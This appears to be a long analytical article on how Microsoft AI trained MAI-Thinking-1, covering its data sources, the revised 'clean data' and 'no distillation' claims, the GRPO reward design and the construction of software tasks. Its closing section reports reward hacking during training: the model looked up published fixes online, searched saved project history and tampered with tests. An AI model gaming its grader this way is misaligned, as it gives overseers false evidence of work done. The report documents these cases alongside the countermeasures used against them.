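| Science and engineering (STEM) | 2.2 | 4.7 | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| Web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.4% | 5.28 |
| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.53 |
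| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.06 |

Good mathematical text was so scarce that Microsoft AI trained the model on it more than five times on average. The company had far more general non-English text than it wanted, and used only 6% of it. Some pages could fit more than one category. A French chemistry page, for example, is counted as science.

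Code makes up a large share of the data because coding counts for half of the score Microsoft optimised. On a private test of graduate-level physics, models did better when the mixture contained more PDFs and more mathematics and science pages, but extra code did not appear to help.

In mid-training, Microsoft AI raised science and mathematics to 35%, kept code at 55% and left 10% for everything else. It drew all of this from the pre-training text. It also set tighter limits on sources that the model seemed to have memorised. To find these, it measured how much of the recent improvement on each source came from tokens that the model already predicted with more than 99% probability.

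The training data's cut-off date varies by source. GitHub code runs to June 2025, web pages to September 2025, web PDFs to December 2025, and books and journals to March 2026. If a programming library changed in August 2025, the data might include an article about the change but no code that uses it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives a single cut-off of July 2025, which matches none of these dates.

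Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a disclosure for the European market dated 12 August, puts the latest data collection in July 2026, a month after the launch and the technical report. The version in public preview may therefore have had further training, but Microsoft AI does not say what data it collected in July or how it used that data.

### What "clean" covers

On 2 June, Microsoft AI announced that it had trained the model on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data". Suleyman told the Build audience much the same, and wrote in his launch post that the company did not "rely on unlicensed or opaque data". But the technical report, published the same day, describes a mixture of licensed and publicly available material.

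Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, initially wondered whether Microsoft had built the first useful coding models not trained on an unlicensed copy of the web. After reading the technical report, he corrected himself, writing that the model had "the same licensing problems as all of the other major LLMs". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* added that Microsoft was probably relying on fair use, the American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

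In its defence, Microsoft AI says it collects public data in line with applicable terms of use and industry standards. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, a file listing pages that a site's owner doesn't want crawled, and similar instructions within pages. Microsoft AI excludes pages behind paywalls and sites on the US government's list of notorious piracy markets. It also checks the ownership and usage rights of the datasets it buys. In a general account of its AI training data, Microsoft says it gets some of it through agreements with publishers and copyright owners.

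These precautions are real, but they don't give Microsoft a licence to use the web pages. WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models Put Clean-Data Promise* (2026) pointed out that respecting an opt-out is different from negotiating permission. An opt-out also covers only the owner's site, so a novelist who blocks crawlers from her own pages has no control over a copy that a fan posts elsewhere. Because Microsoft uses the same crawler, Bingbot, for search and for training, a site that blocks it completely risks disappearing from Bing. Owners who want to opt out of training but stay in the search results have to use the finer controls within their pages.

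The critics are right about the original wording. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1 Flash Data Card* treats licensed and crawled data as separate categories. The card describes the data that the smaller coding model inherited from MAI-Thinking-1's base. Books and journals, at 3.1% of the final mixture, are the only category made up entirely of material that Microsoft AI describes as acquired from providers. The licensed share could be higher, because licensed science books may count as science, but the company gives no total.

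Code is a larger part of the question than the web text critics focused on. Many public projects have licences that set conditions, such as crediting the author, and some have no licence. Microsoft AI's list of the filters it applied to GitHub code includes ones for junk folders, oversized files and data dumps, but no check of each project's licence.

#### The revision of 8 June

Copies of the announcement from before and after 8 June confirm that Microsoft AI changed the wording. In the revised version, it calls the data "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade". It removed both references to licensing and a statement that it had excluded AI-generated content from pre-training. The company kept the new wording when it updated the page again on 12 August.

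Part of Suleyman's post also changed. The old version described all seven new models as built "with zero distillation", which the revised passage omits. "We train from scratch" became "We train our reasoning models from scratch". Further down, Suleyman still wrote that the company avoided unlicensed data and that its datasets were "appropriately licensed". The keynote transcript also kept its reference to "commercially licenced" data.

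Microsoft gives no reason for the changes in either revised post, though the criticism of the preceding days is an obvious candidate.

The new wording is easier to defend, though "traceable" can only mean traceable by Microsoft. The company withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for what it calls privacy, legal, safety and competitive reasons. In the August data summary, it names GitHub, Wikipedia and Common Crawl but describes the most heavily used websites only by type, including news archives, academic publishers, social networks and document-sharing services. A publisher can't tell from these categories whether Microsoft AI trained on its work.

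### What "no distillation" leaves open

Training without another company's model as teacher would be a real change for Microsoft. Its earlier MAI-DS-R1 was an adapted version of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. But the "no distillation" claim allows more than many readers would expect, as Louis-François Bouchard also observed in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*. It permits self-distillation and the use of language models to select the data, write tasks and grade answers.

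The technical report names the models for only some of this work:

| Work | Model |
|---|---|
| Comparing and classifying web pages | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Scoring web pages about code | Qwen3-30B |
| Choosing which sections of science pages to keep | Not named |
| Labelling books by topic and quality | Not named |
| Rewriting textbook problems for reinforcement learning | Not named |
| Estimating how hard those problems are | Four models of different ability, not named |
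| Building software tasks and rewriting their descriptions | Not named |
| Producing the reasoning that later versions learned from | Microsoft AI's own earlier models |

Alibaba's Qwen models influenced which pages MAI-Base-1 was trained on but wrote none of the text, so this is not distillation in the usual sense. The case is less clear for the unnamed models that rewrote problems, for instance by turning multiple-choice questions into open ones so that the model being trained could not score by guessing. During reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts and does not learn to reproduce the question, so an outside model that wrote the question would pass on much less than one that wrote the answer. A grader has more influence than a question writer, because training moves the model towards whatever the grader rewards.

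Microsoft AI answered part of this question in August, when it said in its data summary that it used no publicly available general-purpose models to create synthetic outputs "for direct training". Its internal models produced those outputs and also graded training data for following instructions, using tools and completing longer tasks. Because the statement is limited to "direct" training, it does not rule out that outside models wrote or rewrote some of the tasks.

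Microsoft AI used conversations from consumer Copilot users who had not opted out. Copilot has relied largely on OpenAI's models, so training the new model to imitate Copilot's replies would have been distillation from OpenAI. In the summary, the company says it used the logs as prompts and context, and to train its internal reward models, but not as answers to copy.

Some outside model output almost certainly got into the training data by accident, because by 2025 the web contained a great deal of AI-written text. Microsoft AI used a detector and removed sites with extensive AI-written text, but it claims only to have made "an effort" to exclude such text. Code is harder to screen. The GitHub filters catch files generated by conventional software, but Microsoft AI describes no filter there for code written with AI assistants. Its commit dataset also favours recent work, taking up to 10,000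 of the latest changes from each project. The no-distillation claim is therefore best read as describing what Microsoft AI chose to do.

### What a customer worried about copyright can conclude

Some journalists took the launch claims as a promise of legal safety. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* said the model carried no risk of "billion dollar Anthropic-style settlements". The comparison is only partly sound. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft’s first reasoning model arrives with a provenance pitch*, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion after a court found that storing pirated books for training was not fair use. The same court held that training on lawfully acquired copies could be fair use.

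Microsoft AI's purchases of books and its exclusion of known piracy sites reduce that risk but don't remove it, because people also upload pirated books to ordinary document-sharing services, which the company lists among its largest types of source. These measures also don't settle whether training on crawled pages is lawful. Most recent writing is under copyright, and Microsoft AI confirms in the data summary that the training data includes material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. "Clean" therefore can't mean that the data is free of other people's rights.

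Opinions within Microsoft about using online material to train AI have varied widely. TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO claims any content published online is "freeware"* reported that Suleyman used that word for material available to train AI. Hale (2026), in *Microsoft exec said AI scraping was ‘the largest theft of labor’*, reported that court filings in September 2026 showed someone else at the company had called AI scraping "the largest theft of labor in human history". Constantin (2026), in *'The largest theft of labor in human history'*, reported from the same case that Microsoft's own figures showed Copilot cutting visits to news sites by up to 94%. These figures could matter in court because American judges consider harm to the market for the original work when they assess fair use. But the figures concern Copilot and do not establish that Microsoft broke the law in training MAI-Thinking-1.

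A customer can reasonably conclude that Microsoft AI bought some of its data, avoided known piracy sites, followed published opt-outs and did not set out to copy a competitor's model. The published evidence doesn't show that Microsoft holds a licence for every work, or that a particular work is absent from the training data. An organisation whose rules forbid tools trained on unlicensed material therefore can't use that evidence to justify approving this one.

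For other buyers, the contract matters more than the word "clean". TechRadar noted that Microsoft has offered users of its generative AI tools protection in copyright cases, so a buyer should check whether and how that protection covers this model. ComplexDiscovery advises asking whether the supplier will put its claims about the data into the contract, whether it will show evidence of its licences, and whether protection against legal claims continues after the customer fine-tunes the model. The last question is especially relevant because Microsoft is encouraging customers to adapt its MAI models using their own data.

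## Teaching the model to reason by trial and reward

MAI-Base-1 had to learn to reason by trial and error, because Microsoft AI had given it no worked examples. That took thousands of updates to its parameters, and faults too small to matter in a short run could build up and ruin a long one, so much of the engineering at this stage went into keeping the training stable.

A base model continues whatever text it receives and isn't set up to answer questions. For the first attempts, the team therefore placed each question inside a short text borrowed from DeepSeek's work on its R1 model. The text describes an assistant that thinks before answering, and it ends where the thinking should begin, so MAI-Base-1 continued it by writing some reasoning.

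Microsoft AI trained its three specialist models with the same recipe, in separate runs it calls climbs. The longest climb covered science, mathematics and competitive programming, and was meant to build the model's core reasoning ability.

### Learning from a group of attempts

The recipe starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its work on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question. This saves memory, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it takes far more answers per question, because each answer's score has to be judged against the others.

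For each problem, the model first writes 16 attempts, or rollouts, and a grader marks them. The training system keeps the problem only if 5% to 80% are right, which means between one and 12 of the 16. If the problem passes, the model writes a full group of 128 rollouts, and the problem goes into training if 10% to 80% of those are right. (Microsoft AI counts the first 16 as part of the 128 in one passage and as additional to them in another.) Stopping after 16 avoids most of the computation for a problem that is much too hard or too easy, but it also drops some useful problems by chance. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 16 attempts will fail about 19% of the time.

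Each rollout in the full group then gets a number called its advantage:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

R is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the whole group's rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 32 of the 128 answers are right. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. A right answer gets 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and a wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these values. Because there are three times as many wrong answers as right ones, the values across the group sum to zero.

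The same sum for other pass rates shows that the rarer result in a group always counts for more:

| Share of right answers | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| 25% | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 50% | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 80% | 0.40 | +0.50 | −2.00 |

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the model takes a pointless detour and still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the detour along with the step that solved the problem. The method relies on a large number of rollouts to correct this. Pointless detours also appear in failed rollouts, so their effects should largely cancel, while useful steps appear mostly in successful ones.

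In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that the standard deviation also determines how strongly a problem changes the model. With right-or-wrong rewards, the update is the difference between the right and the wrong answers multiplied by the group's standard deviation. It is largest when half the answers are right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. Using 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight answers would produce no update. This is a good reason to filter problems by pass rate, as Microsoft AI does.

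Their formula also helps explain why the groups are so large. A problem with a 50% pass rate needs a group of 51 answers for the average update to reach 99% of the size it would have with an unlimited group, and a problem with a 10% pass rate needs 144. Microsoft's group size of 128 is therefore more than most problems need and about right for the hardest ones that get through the filter.

#### Biases in the formula

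*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, because the standard deviation is small for those problems. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division for this reason. Microsoft AI kept it, but its filter limits the inflation. Compared with an evenly split group, the division boosts a group with 10% right answers by a factor of 1.67. Without the filter, a group with one right answer out of 128 would be boosted by a factor of 5.7.

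The filter also introduces a smaller bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) showed that discarding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong makes GRPO underestimate the advantage of right answers to hard problems, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. Microsoft's stricter cut-off should have a similar effect. If the model's true chance of solving a problem is 8%, the problem only enters training when at least 10% of a group's answers happen to be right. Those right answers then get an advantage of at most 3.0, compared with 3.4 at the true rate.

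Microsoft AI did remove another known bias, related to answer length. The original GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. Each token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets only a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000, so the model has less reason to avoid long, rambling failures. *DAPO* (2025) proposed averaging over all the tokens in a group at once. Microsoft's version averages over all the tokens in the training batch, which gives each one equal weight.

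### Two limits on the size of an update

By the time the model learns from an answer, it is usually a few updates ahead of the version that wrote it. GRPO tracks this change with a ratio, which is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was written. If a token has gone from 10% to 20%, its ratio is 2. A successful answer stops raising a token's probability once the ratio passes an upper bound, and a failed answer stops lowering it once the ratio falls below a lower bound. These bounds prevent one lucky or unlucky group of answers from changing the model too much.

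Microsoft AI found that the upper bound needed careful tuning because of its effect on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy collapses, the model writes nearly the same answer every time and has nothing to compare. If it explodes, the answers become increasingly random. The team therefore let the training program move the bound:

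upper bound = 1/(1 − ε) + k

With ε set to 0.6, the lower bound is 0.4 and the upper bound starts at 2.5, so at first a token's probability can rise or fall by the same factor. After each update, the program raises k by 0.25 if entropy is below its target and lowers it by 0.25 if entropy is above. Since k ranges from 0 to 2.5, the upper bound ranges from 2.5 to 5.0. A token that starts at 10% can reach 25% at the tightest setting and 50% at the loosest. Loosening the bound helps unlikely tokens most, because a token already at 90% has little room to rise.

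The target entropy is 0.3, measured in natural logarithms, which is about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 91% and 9%. At this level, the model is fairly sure of most tokens but still tries alternatives. Microsoft AI reports that moving the bound worked better than the common method of adding an entropy bonus to the training objective.

The team's other change concerns tokens in a failed answer that have become more likely since the model wrote it. The update should push these tokens back down, and GRPO deliberately sets no limit on how hard. The push grows with the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a token that has gone from 1% to 60% gets a push 60 times as strong as one that has not moved. A few such tokens can dominate a whole update. Microsoft AI saw this cause catastrophic spikes in the size of updates, so it set an outer limit of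 50 on the ratio, and tokens beyond that no longer contribute. The company reports fewer spikes and steadier progress as a result, but gives no figures.

### What the reward counts

The reward in the advantage formula has three parts:

R = R_task + 0.5 × R_lang − 0.25 × R_len

R_task depends on the kind of task. For a mathematics problem, it is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. The climb for helpfulness and safety uses judgements of quality and safety instead.

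R_lang rewards the model for reasoning in English. It starts at 1 and loses 0.005 for every word in another language, so it reaches zero at 200 words. Microsoft AI added it to keep training stable. As answers grew longer, foreign words began to appear in the model's reasoning, while the probabilities computed by the system that wrote the answers and the system that learned from them began to diverge. Microsoft AI chose English because it dominates the training data. The rule covers only the reasoning, but it encourages the model to reason in English even when the question is in Portuguese.

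R_len discourages long answers to easy problems. It is the problem's pass rate multiplied by the length of the answer as a fraction of the maximum allowed. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time and its answer uses 24,000 of the 32,000 tokens allowed, R_len is 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45, and the answer's reward drops by a quarter of that, about 0.11. If the model solves the problem only 15% of the time, the reward for an answer of the same length drops by about 0.03, so the model can reason for longer on harder problems with less penalty.

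With these weights, a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. The filter removes problems with a pass rate above 80%, so the length penalty can't exceed 0.2. A right answer that is as long as possible and full of foreign words still scores 0.8, while a short wrong answer in perfect English scores just under 0.5. The two extra terms mostly affect which of several right answers gets the most reward.

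### Five million problems with answers to check

Few sources provide problems with checkable answers in a usable form, so Microsoft AI processed millions of documents, including textbooks, academic PDFs, forum discussions and competition archives, and bought more problems from suppliers. This produced a collection of more than 5 million problems, of which about 550,000 are the most challenging. Mathematics accounts for 58.5%, physics for 13.2%, and chemistry for 10.9%. Biology accounts for only 1.9%, so most of the science problems have a number or a formula as their answer.

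Software first turned each scanned textbook page into text and rebuilt the book's structure, fixing numbering errors and rejoining exercises split across pages. A language model then labelled the questions and answers. Textbooks often print exercises at the end of a chapter and solutions at the back of the book, so the system had to match them. It searched for candidates with a suitable position and similar content, and a language model picked the best. Further steps removed questions that had no checkable answer, contained personal information or gave away the solution.

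A third of the problems originally asked for proofs, which are hard to mark without a judge stronger than the model being trained. Microsoft AI had language models rewrite them as questions with a definite answer. "Prove that the sum is 12", for example, could become "Find the sum". The system made each conversion three times and dropped the problem if the results didn't agree. The converted questions test less than the originals did, because a model can find the right number without being able to prove it.

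The team estimated each problem's difficulty by having four models of different ability try it several times. Printed answer keys contain mistakes, and a wrong key is particularly harmful in reinforcement learning because training then penalizes every correct solution. When even the strongest of the four models rarely matched the key, a judge compared the key with that model's most common answer, without being told which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the team dropped the problem.

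This is a sensible way to find errors across millions of problems, but on a tricky problem the judge may make the same mistake as most solvers and reject a correct answer key. The collection could therefore lack some of the most valuable problems, those on which strong models are confidently wrong. Microsoft AI does not report how many problems it removed this way or how often the judge was right.

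Attempts are marked with the help of SymPy, an algebra program that can confirm that two expressions are equal, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. When this isn't enough, an AI judge decides. In its benchmark tests, Microsoft AI uses OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the judge and tells it to accept 9.42 for 9.43 unless the question demands more precision. The company doesn't identify the judge it used during training.

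The competitive programming problems came from separate sources, because textbooks rarely include the tests needed to check whether a program works. Microsoft AI gathered 160,000 problems from suppliers and selected sites, covering 17 programming languages. Each problem comes with test cases and limits on time and memory, and the team checked that known solutions passed. The team also searched both collections for duplicates and for near-copies of questions from the benchmarks it planned to report results on.

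### Longer answers and better habits

At the start of training, the model could write at most 8,000 tokens per answer. The team doubled the limit four times, to 128,000. Early on, long answers are mostly a waste, because a model that can't yet reason well gains little from more space. They also take more compute, since a group of 128 answers can use about 1 million tokens at the lowest limit and more than 16 million at the highest.

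The length penalty weakened as the limit grew, because it depends on the fraction of the limit that an answer uses. On a problem with a 50% pass rate, the penalty for an 8,000-token answer was 0.125 at first and less than 0.016 once the limit was 64,000. The team removed the penalty when the limit reached 128,000. Many answers stayed far below these limits. The finished model can benefit somewhat from a higher limit than it had in training. With 256,000 tokens, it scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 95.0% at 128,000, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions didn't change.

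In an appendix, Microsoft AI compares the reasoning of weaker and stronger versions of the model on the same problems. One competition problem asks for the sum of the three values of k for which a certain function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive points. The weaker version used the numbers in the formula to guess where those points might be and answered 704. The stronger version derived four candidates for k, 8, 32, 200 and 512, and tested each. It rejected 512 because that value would put one of the two points below zero, and correctly answered 240.

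Another problem is to count the triples of whole numbers whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. The weaker version assumed that numbers not divisible by 3 keep distinct remainders when cubed, which would have made the problem much simpler. This is false, since 1 and 4 leave different remainders when divided by 9, but their cubes, 1 and 64, both leave a remainder of 1. The stronger version worked out that the cube of any number not divisible by 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and built its solution on that.

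One example involves placing coloured chips on a grid until no more fit under the rules. Both versions at some point treated an empty grid as full. The weaker one never revisited this and answered 1,024. The stronger one found that a chip would fit, wrote "Wait, let's re-examine", and tried its argument on a grid with a single square.

Nobody deliberately gave the model worked examples of checking its own work in this way. But the base model had read plenty of writing in which people catch their own mistakes, and it had probably seen some AI-written reasoning that slipped through the filters. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made an existing behavior more common instead of creating a new one. Microsoft AI chose these excerpts to illustrate a pattern and doesn't count how often each version checks its work, so the excerpts can't show how large the change was.

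### Collapses and restarts

Several of the climbs failed part-way through because of how Microsoft AI divided the work between its chips. In Rocket, the system it built for reinforcement learning, some chips generate answers and others train the model on them. Generating answers takes much longer, since the model produces one token at a time. The largest job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the generation after those used in pre-training, with 4,096 generating answers and 768 training the model.

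Rocket lets the learning chips keep updating the model while the writing chips are still working on long answers. After every five updates, the learning chips send the new parameters to the writing chips. The two groups divide the model's parameters differently, so at the start of a job Rocket works out which pieces each chip must send and where. Servers fail regularly when a job uses thousands of chips, so Rocket restarts them and gives their unfinished answers to other servers.

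Not waiting means that some answers come from an outdated version of the model. Rocket discards any answer from a version more than 40 updates old. Long answers take the most time and tend to belong to the hardest problems, so this rule probably removes some of the most useful answers. As answers got longer, the team also made each update 10% smaller so the model would move away more slowly from the version that wrote them.

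Rounding caused more serious trouble. The writing chips run SGLang, an open-source program, while the learning chips run Microsoft AI's own training software. The two programs do their sums differently and so round differently, which means the same model can give a token slightly different probabilities on each side. The ratio in GRPO then moves away from 1 although the model hasn't changed, and training responds to the rounding difference. In a mixture of experts, a small rounding difference can also make the router choose a different expert, which changes the result much more.

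Early in the project, such errors sometimes built up over a long run until the model's scores suddenly dropped. Restoring a copy saved before the drop often didn't help, because the errors had affected the parameters many updates earlier.

Microsoft AI reduced the mismatch in three ways. First, it used 16-bit numbers for both writing and learning, although much of pre-training had used the faster 8-bit ones. Second, it recorded which experts the router chose while the model wrote an answer, and made the learning chips use the same ones. Third, it limited the learning chips' calculations to the tokens the model could have picked. When writing, the model picks only from the most likely tokens that together make up 97% of the probability. The calculations had at first included all the other tokens too, which could ruin a run within a few updates.

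#### Starting again from the model's own answers

When a reinforcement learning run had already collapsed, the team recovered its progress through self-distillation. It collected answers that the model had written before the collapse and trained a copy of the model saved at the end of mid-training to imitate them. The copy's reasoning became about as good as the original's, without the damaged parameters, and the team resumed reinforcement learning from there. The team used the same method to move its progress to a newer base model, to replace the borrowed prompt with Microsoft's own chat format, and to leave out answers that had cheated the grader.

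In Microsoft AI's tests, training on about a million answers was enough for the copy to match the earlier model. Using many more brought little benefit and risked making the copy's answers so uniform that further reinforcement learning would have no differences to learn from. Answers to many different problems were more useful than many answers to the same ones. Taking answers from several late stages of a reinforcement learning run worked better than taking them all from the last, probably because they were more varied, but answers from very early stages did harm.

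More surprisingly, a mixture of right and wrong answers worked about as well as right answers alone, possibly because a failed attempt can still demonstrate useful habits, such as trying a case or checking a step. In the end, the team used only correct answers because it had more than enough of them.

The team used 15% dropout, as it had in pre-training, which kept the copy's answers varied. It also made the penalty for uneven use of experts a thousand times stronger than in reinforcement learning, because mathematics problems are much less varied than web text and the router tends to send them to a few experts. A strong penalty during reinforcement learning slowed the model's progress, but one applied beforehand had a lasting effect.

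One of Microsoft AI's main claims is that scores rose log-linearly over thousands of updates, meaning that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last. Because of these restarts, the climb was a chain of shorter runs, although the published curves look like one long run. A second version of the chart marks the restarts and the changes of base model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better base models. The later base models also began with reasoning copied from their predecessors, so only the first learned to reason entirely by trial and error.

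The restarts became less frequent as the software improved. Microsoft AI doesn't say how many answers the model wrote in total or how many chip-hours the climbs took, so outsiders can't estimate the cost of reinforcement learning from the published figures, as they can for pre-training.

### Merging three specialists

Training the three specialists separately let teams work in parallel. Microsoft AI then combined them, again using self-distillation, by collecting answers from all three and training a single model to imitate them, with four passes through the collection. For the science and software specialists, it took correct answers from several stages of their training and removed only the badly garbled ones. Answers from the helpfulness and safety specialist also had to pass checks on style and structure.

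| Specialist | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Software work and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The two columns differ so much because an average example from the science specialist is about 26 times as long as one from the helpfulness specialist. The team found that it should balance the mixture by number of examples. Helpfulness and safety make up a very small share of the tokens, but Microsoft AI reports that this did not harm the model's abilities in either area.

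The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different way to merge specialists, used for a much smaller model with 16 billion parameters. The combined model writes its own answers, and the appropriate specialist then adjusts the probability of each token, so the combined model can learn from its own mistakes. Microsoft's method is simpler and can reuse existing answers, but the combined model trains only on successful answers from other models.

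A short final round of reinforcement learning turned the combined model into MAI-Thinking-1. It followed the recipe for helpfulness and safety and aimed to improve the model's style, make it safer and stop it from refusing harmless requests. The team kept the limit of 128,000 tokens and included a small share of science and programming problems, because without them the model slowly got worse at complex reasoning.

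## Training on software and tool-use tasks

To train its specialist in software work and tool use, Microsoft AI kept its reinforcement learning recipe but let each attempt run over many steps. Unlike a mathematics problem, which ends with a single answer, fixing a bug involves reading code, trying a change, seeing an error and trying again. At each step, the model writes its reasoning and calls a tool. A separate program runs the call and adds the result to the text so far, which the model then continues. The attempt ends when the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on steps, text length or time.

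A grader then scores the whole attempt. As in the science training, every token gets the same credit, so a step that finds the bug counts no more than one that opens the wrong file.

Long attempts would take a lot of computation if the model had to process all the earlier text again at each step. Because that text never changes during an attempt, the servers can store their calculations for it and reuse them. Microsoft AI reports that in its main runs the servers could reuse calculations for 97% to 98% of the input.

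### One software task from start to finish

Each software task comes in a container, a sealed package with a project's code and all the other software it needs to run. The code is as it was just before a developer fixed a particular problem. For example, suppose a calendar program failed to show birthdays on 29 February until a developer fixed it. The model would receive the program from before the fix, along with a description of the fault.

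The model has two tools, a command line and a text editor. It can use the command line to search the code, run programs and install missing software. The editor replaces one passage in a file with another, and the edit fails if the passage to be replaced doesn't match the file exactly or appears more than once. In the calendar task, the model might search for the function that handles yearly events, write a short script that reproduces the fault, correct the function and run the project's existing tests.

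When the model finishes, the grader adds tests that the model has not seen, which the developer wrote along with the original fix. Microsoft AI works out in advance what each test should do by running the project's tests twice, first with the new tests but not the fix, and then with both. Tests that go from failing to passing check whether the model has solved the problem, while those that pass both times check whether the rest of the program still works.

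The grader needs both kinds of test. Suppose the calendar has 60 old tests that pass before and after the fix, and two new ones that pass only after it. If the grader used only the old tests, a model that changed nothing would get full marks. With only the new ones, a model could pass by treating every year as a leap year, which would restore the missing birthdays but add an extra day to most years.

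Code can pass tests and still be hard to read or maintain. Microsoft AI can add rewards from AI judges for qualities such as how well the model interpreted the task, but it doesn't say how much weight these rewards get.

### From 102 million pull requests to 265,617 tasks

Microsoft AI took its tasks from public GitHub projects, using a method inspired by an earlier project called SWE-rebench. It started with 102 million pull requests and kept about one in 384:

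| Stage | Tasks left | Share of previous stage | Why tasks dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million | | |
| Suitable changes with a linked issue | 4.87 million | 4.8% | Never merged, too many files, no tests or no linked issue |
| Project built in a container | 2.08 million | 43% | Missing software or other build errors |
| Usable test signal | 745,452 | 36% | No test went from failing to passing |
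| Verified in the training system | 265,617 | 36% | Wrong or inconsistent test results |

An issue is a bug report or feature request, and it gives the task a problem statement. At the first stage, Microsoft AI also required that the project had accepted the change and that the change touched fewer than 15 files and included both code and tests.

Next, an AI agent read each project and wrote instructions for building it in a container. Old projects often depend on software that has since changed or disappeared, and more than half of the candidates failed at this step. Microsoft AI then ran the tests with and without the developer's fix, and kept only tasks in which the fix made at least one failing test pass.

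In the last stage, Microsoft AI moved the tasks to its training system and checked several times that the original fix passed and an empty change failed. Some correct fixes failed because the training system had stricter limits on time, memory or internet access. The team also removed tasks whose tests gave different results on repeated runs.

Such unreliable tests are especially harmful in this kind of training. If a test passes half the time whatever the model does, the task seems to have a 50% pass rate, so it would get through the difficulty filter and produce some of the largest updates, all based on chance. Microsoft AI's launch announcement called every verified environment "deterministic", and these checks mostly support that. But a test that randomly fails once in a hundred runs would get through all five checks about 95% of the time.

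The 265,617 tasks come from 94,044 repositories, an average of fewer than three each, so the model could not do well by learning the conventions of a few large projects. The selection still favours modest, well-documented changes in projects that have tests and are easy to build. The model got less practice in redesigning large systems or working on code without tests, which programmers also often do.

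Producing the tasks also took a lot of computation by language models. The system made about 20 tasks a minute on 10,000 processor cores, limited mainly by how much text its language models could process. They could handle up to 12 million tokens a minute, or about 600,000 for each successful task, including tokens used on failures. At this rate, the collection would take between nine and 26 days to build, depending on whether the 20 tasks a minute were counted at the last stage or the one before it. Microsoft AI introduced two more models for programming, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, on 17 November in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026).

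The machines that built the containers had to run unfamiliar code from the internet, so Microsoft AI kept them separate from the machines that managed the process and gave them no passwords for its data storage or internal services.

#### Possible overlap with the benchmarks

Microsoft AI checked its pre-training text and its science and competitive programming problems for overlap with benchmarks. It describes no such check for these software tasks, although SWE-Bench Verified also consists of issues and fixes from public GitHub projects. The team may have checked without mentioning it, but an overlap of just 25 of the benchmark's 500 tasks could affect the score by up to five percentage points.

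### Rewriting vague descriptions and reusing failed tasks

Many tasks passed every technical check but had poor descriptions. Developers often write for colleagues who already know the problem, and some descriptions were little more than "fix things", so the model would have to guess what the hidden tests required. In the calendar example, the model couldn't tell from a description such as "leap years broken" whether a 29 February birthday should appear on 28 February or 1 March in ordinary years, even if only one of them would pass the tests.

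Microsoft AI had an AI agent inspect each task's description, code and tests. The agent scored the task on how clear it was, how good its tests were, whether it gave away the answer and whether the model could realistically solve it. It then rewrote weak descriptions to match what the tests required. A good rewrite of the calendar task would state the date the birthday should appear on without naming the function to change.

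This makes the reward fairer, because the model is no longer penalized for a reasonable guess. However, it may make training less like real work, where a user's request can be as vague as the original descriptions and the right response may be to ask a question. Microsoft AI does not say how many descriptions the agent rewrote or how many of the 265,617 tasks were used in the end.

About 1.8 million projects built successfully but failed at a later stage. Many of them still ran properly and had failed only because of weak tests or a poor description. Microsoft AI used some of them to generate new problems with new tests. The launch announcement's phrase "graded by real test suites" therefore describes the tasks taken directly from pull requests better than these synthetic ones. Microsoft AI does not say how many synthetic software tasks it made.

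### How the model cheated

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. Microsoft AI used a language model to look for it in the attempts, and people reviewed the examples it flagged. They found three main kinds:

| What the model did | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Looked up the published fix on the internet | Block internet access, or allow only what the task needs |
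| Searched the project's saved history for the fix | Remove everything saved after the task's starting point |
| Tampered with the tests | Hide the new tests until grading and restore any test files the model changed |

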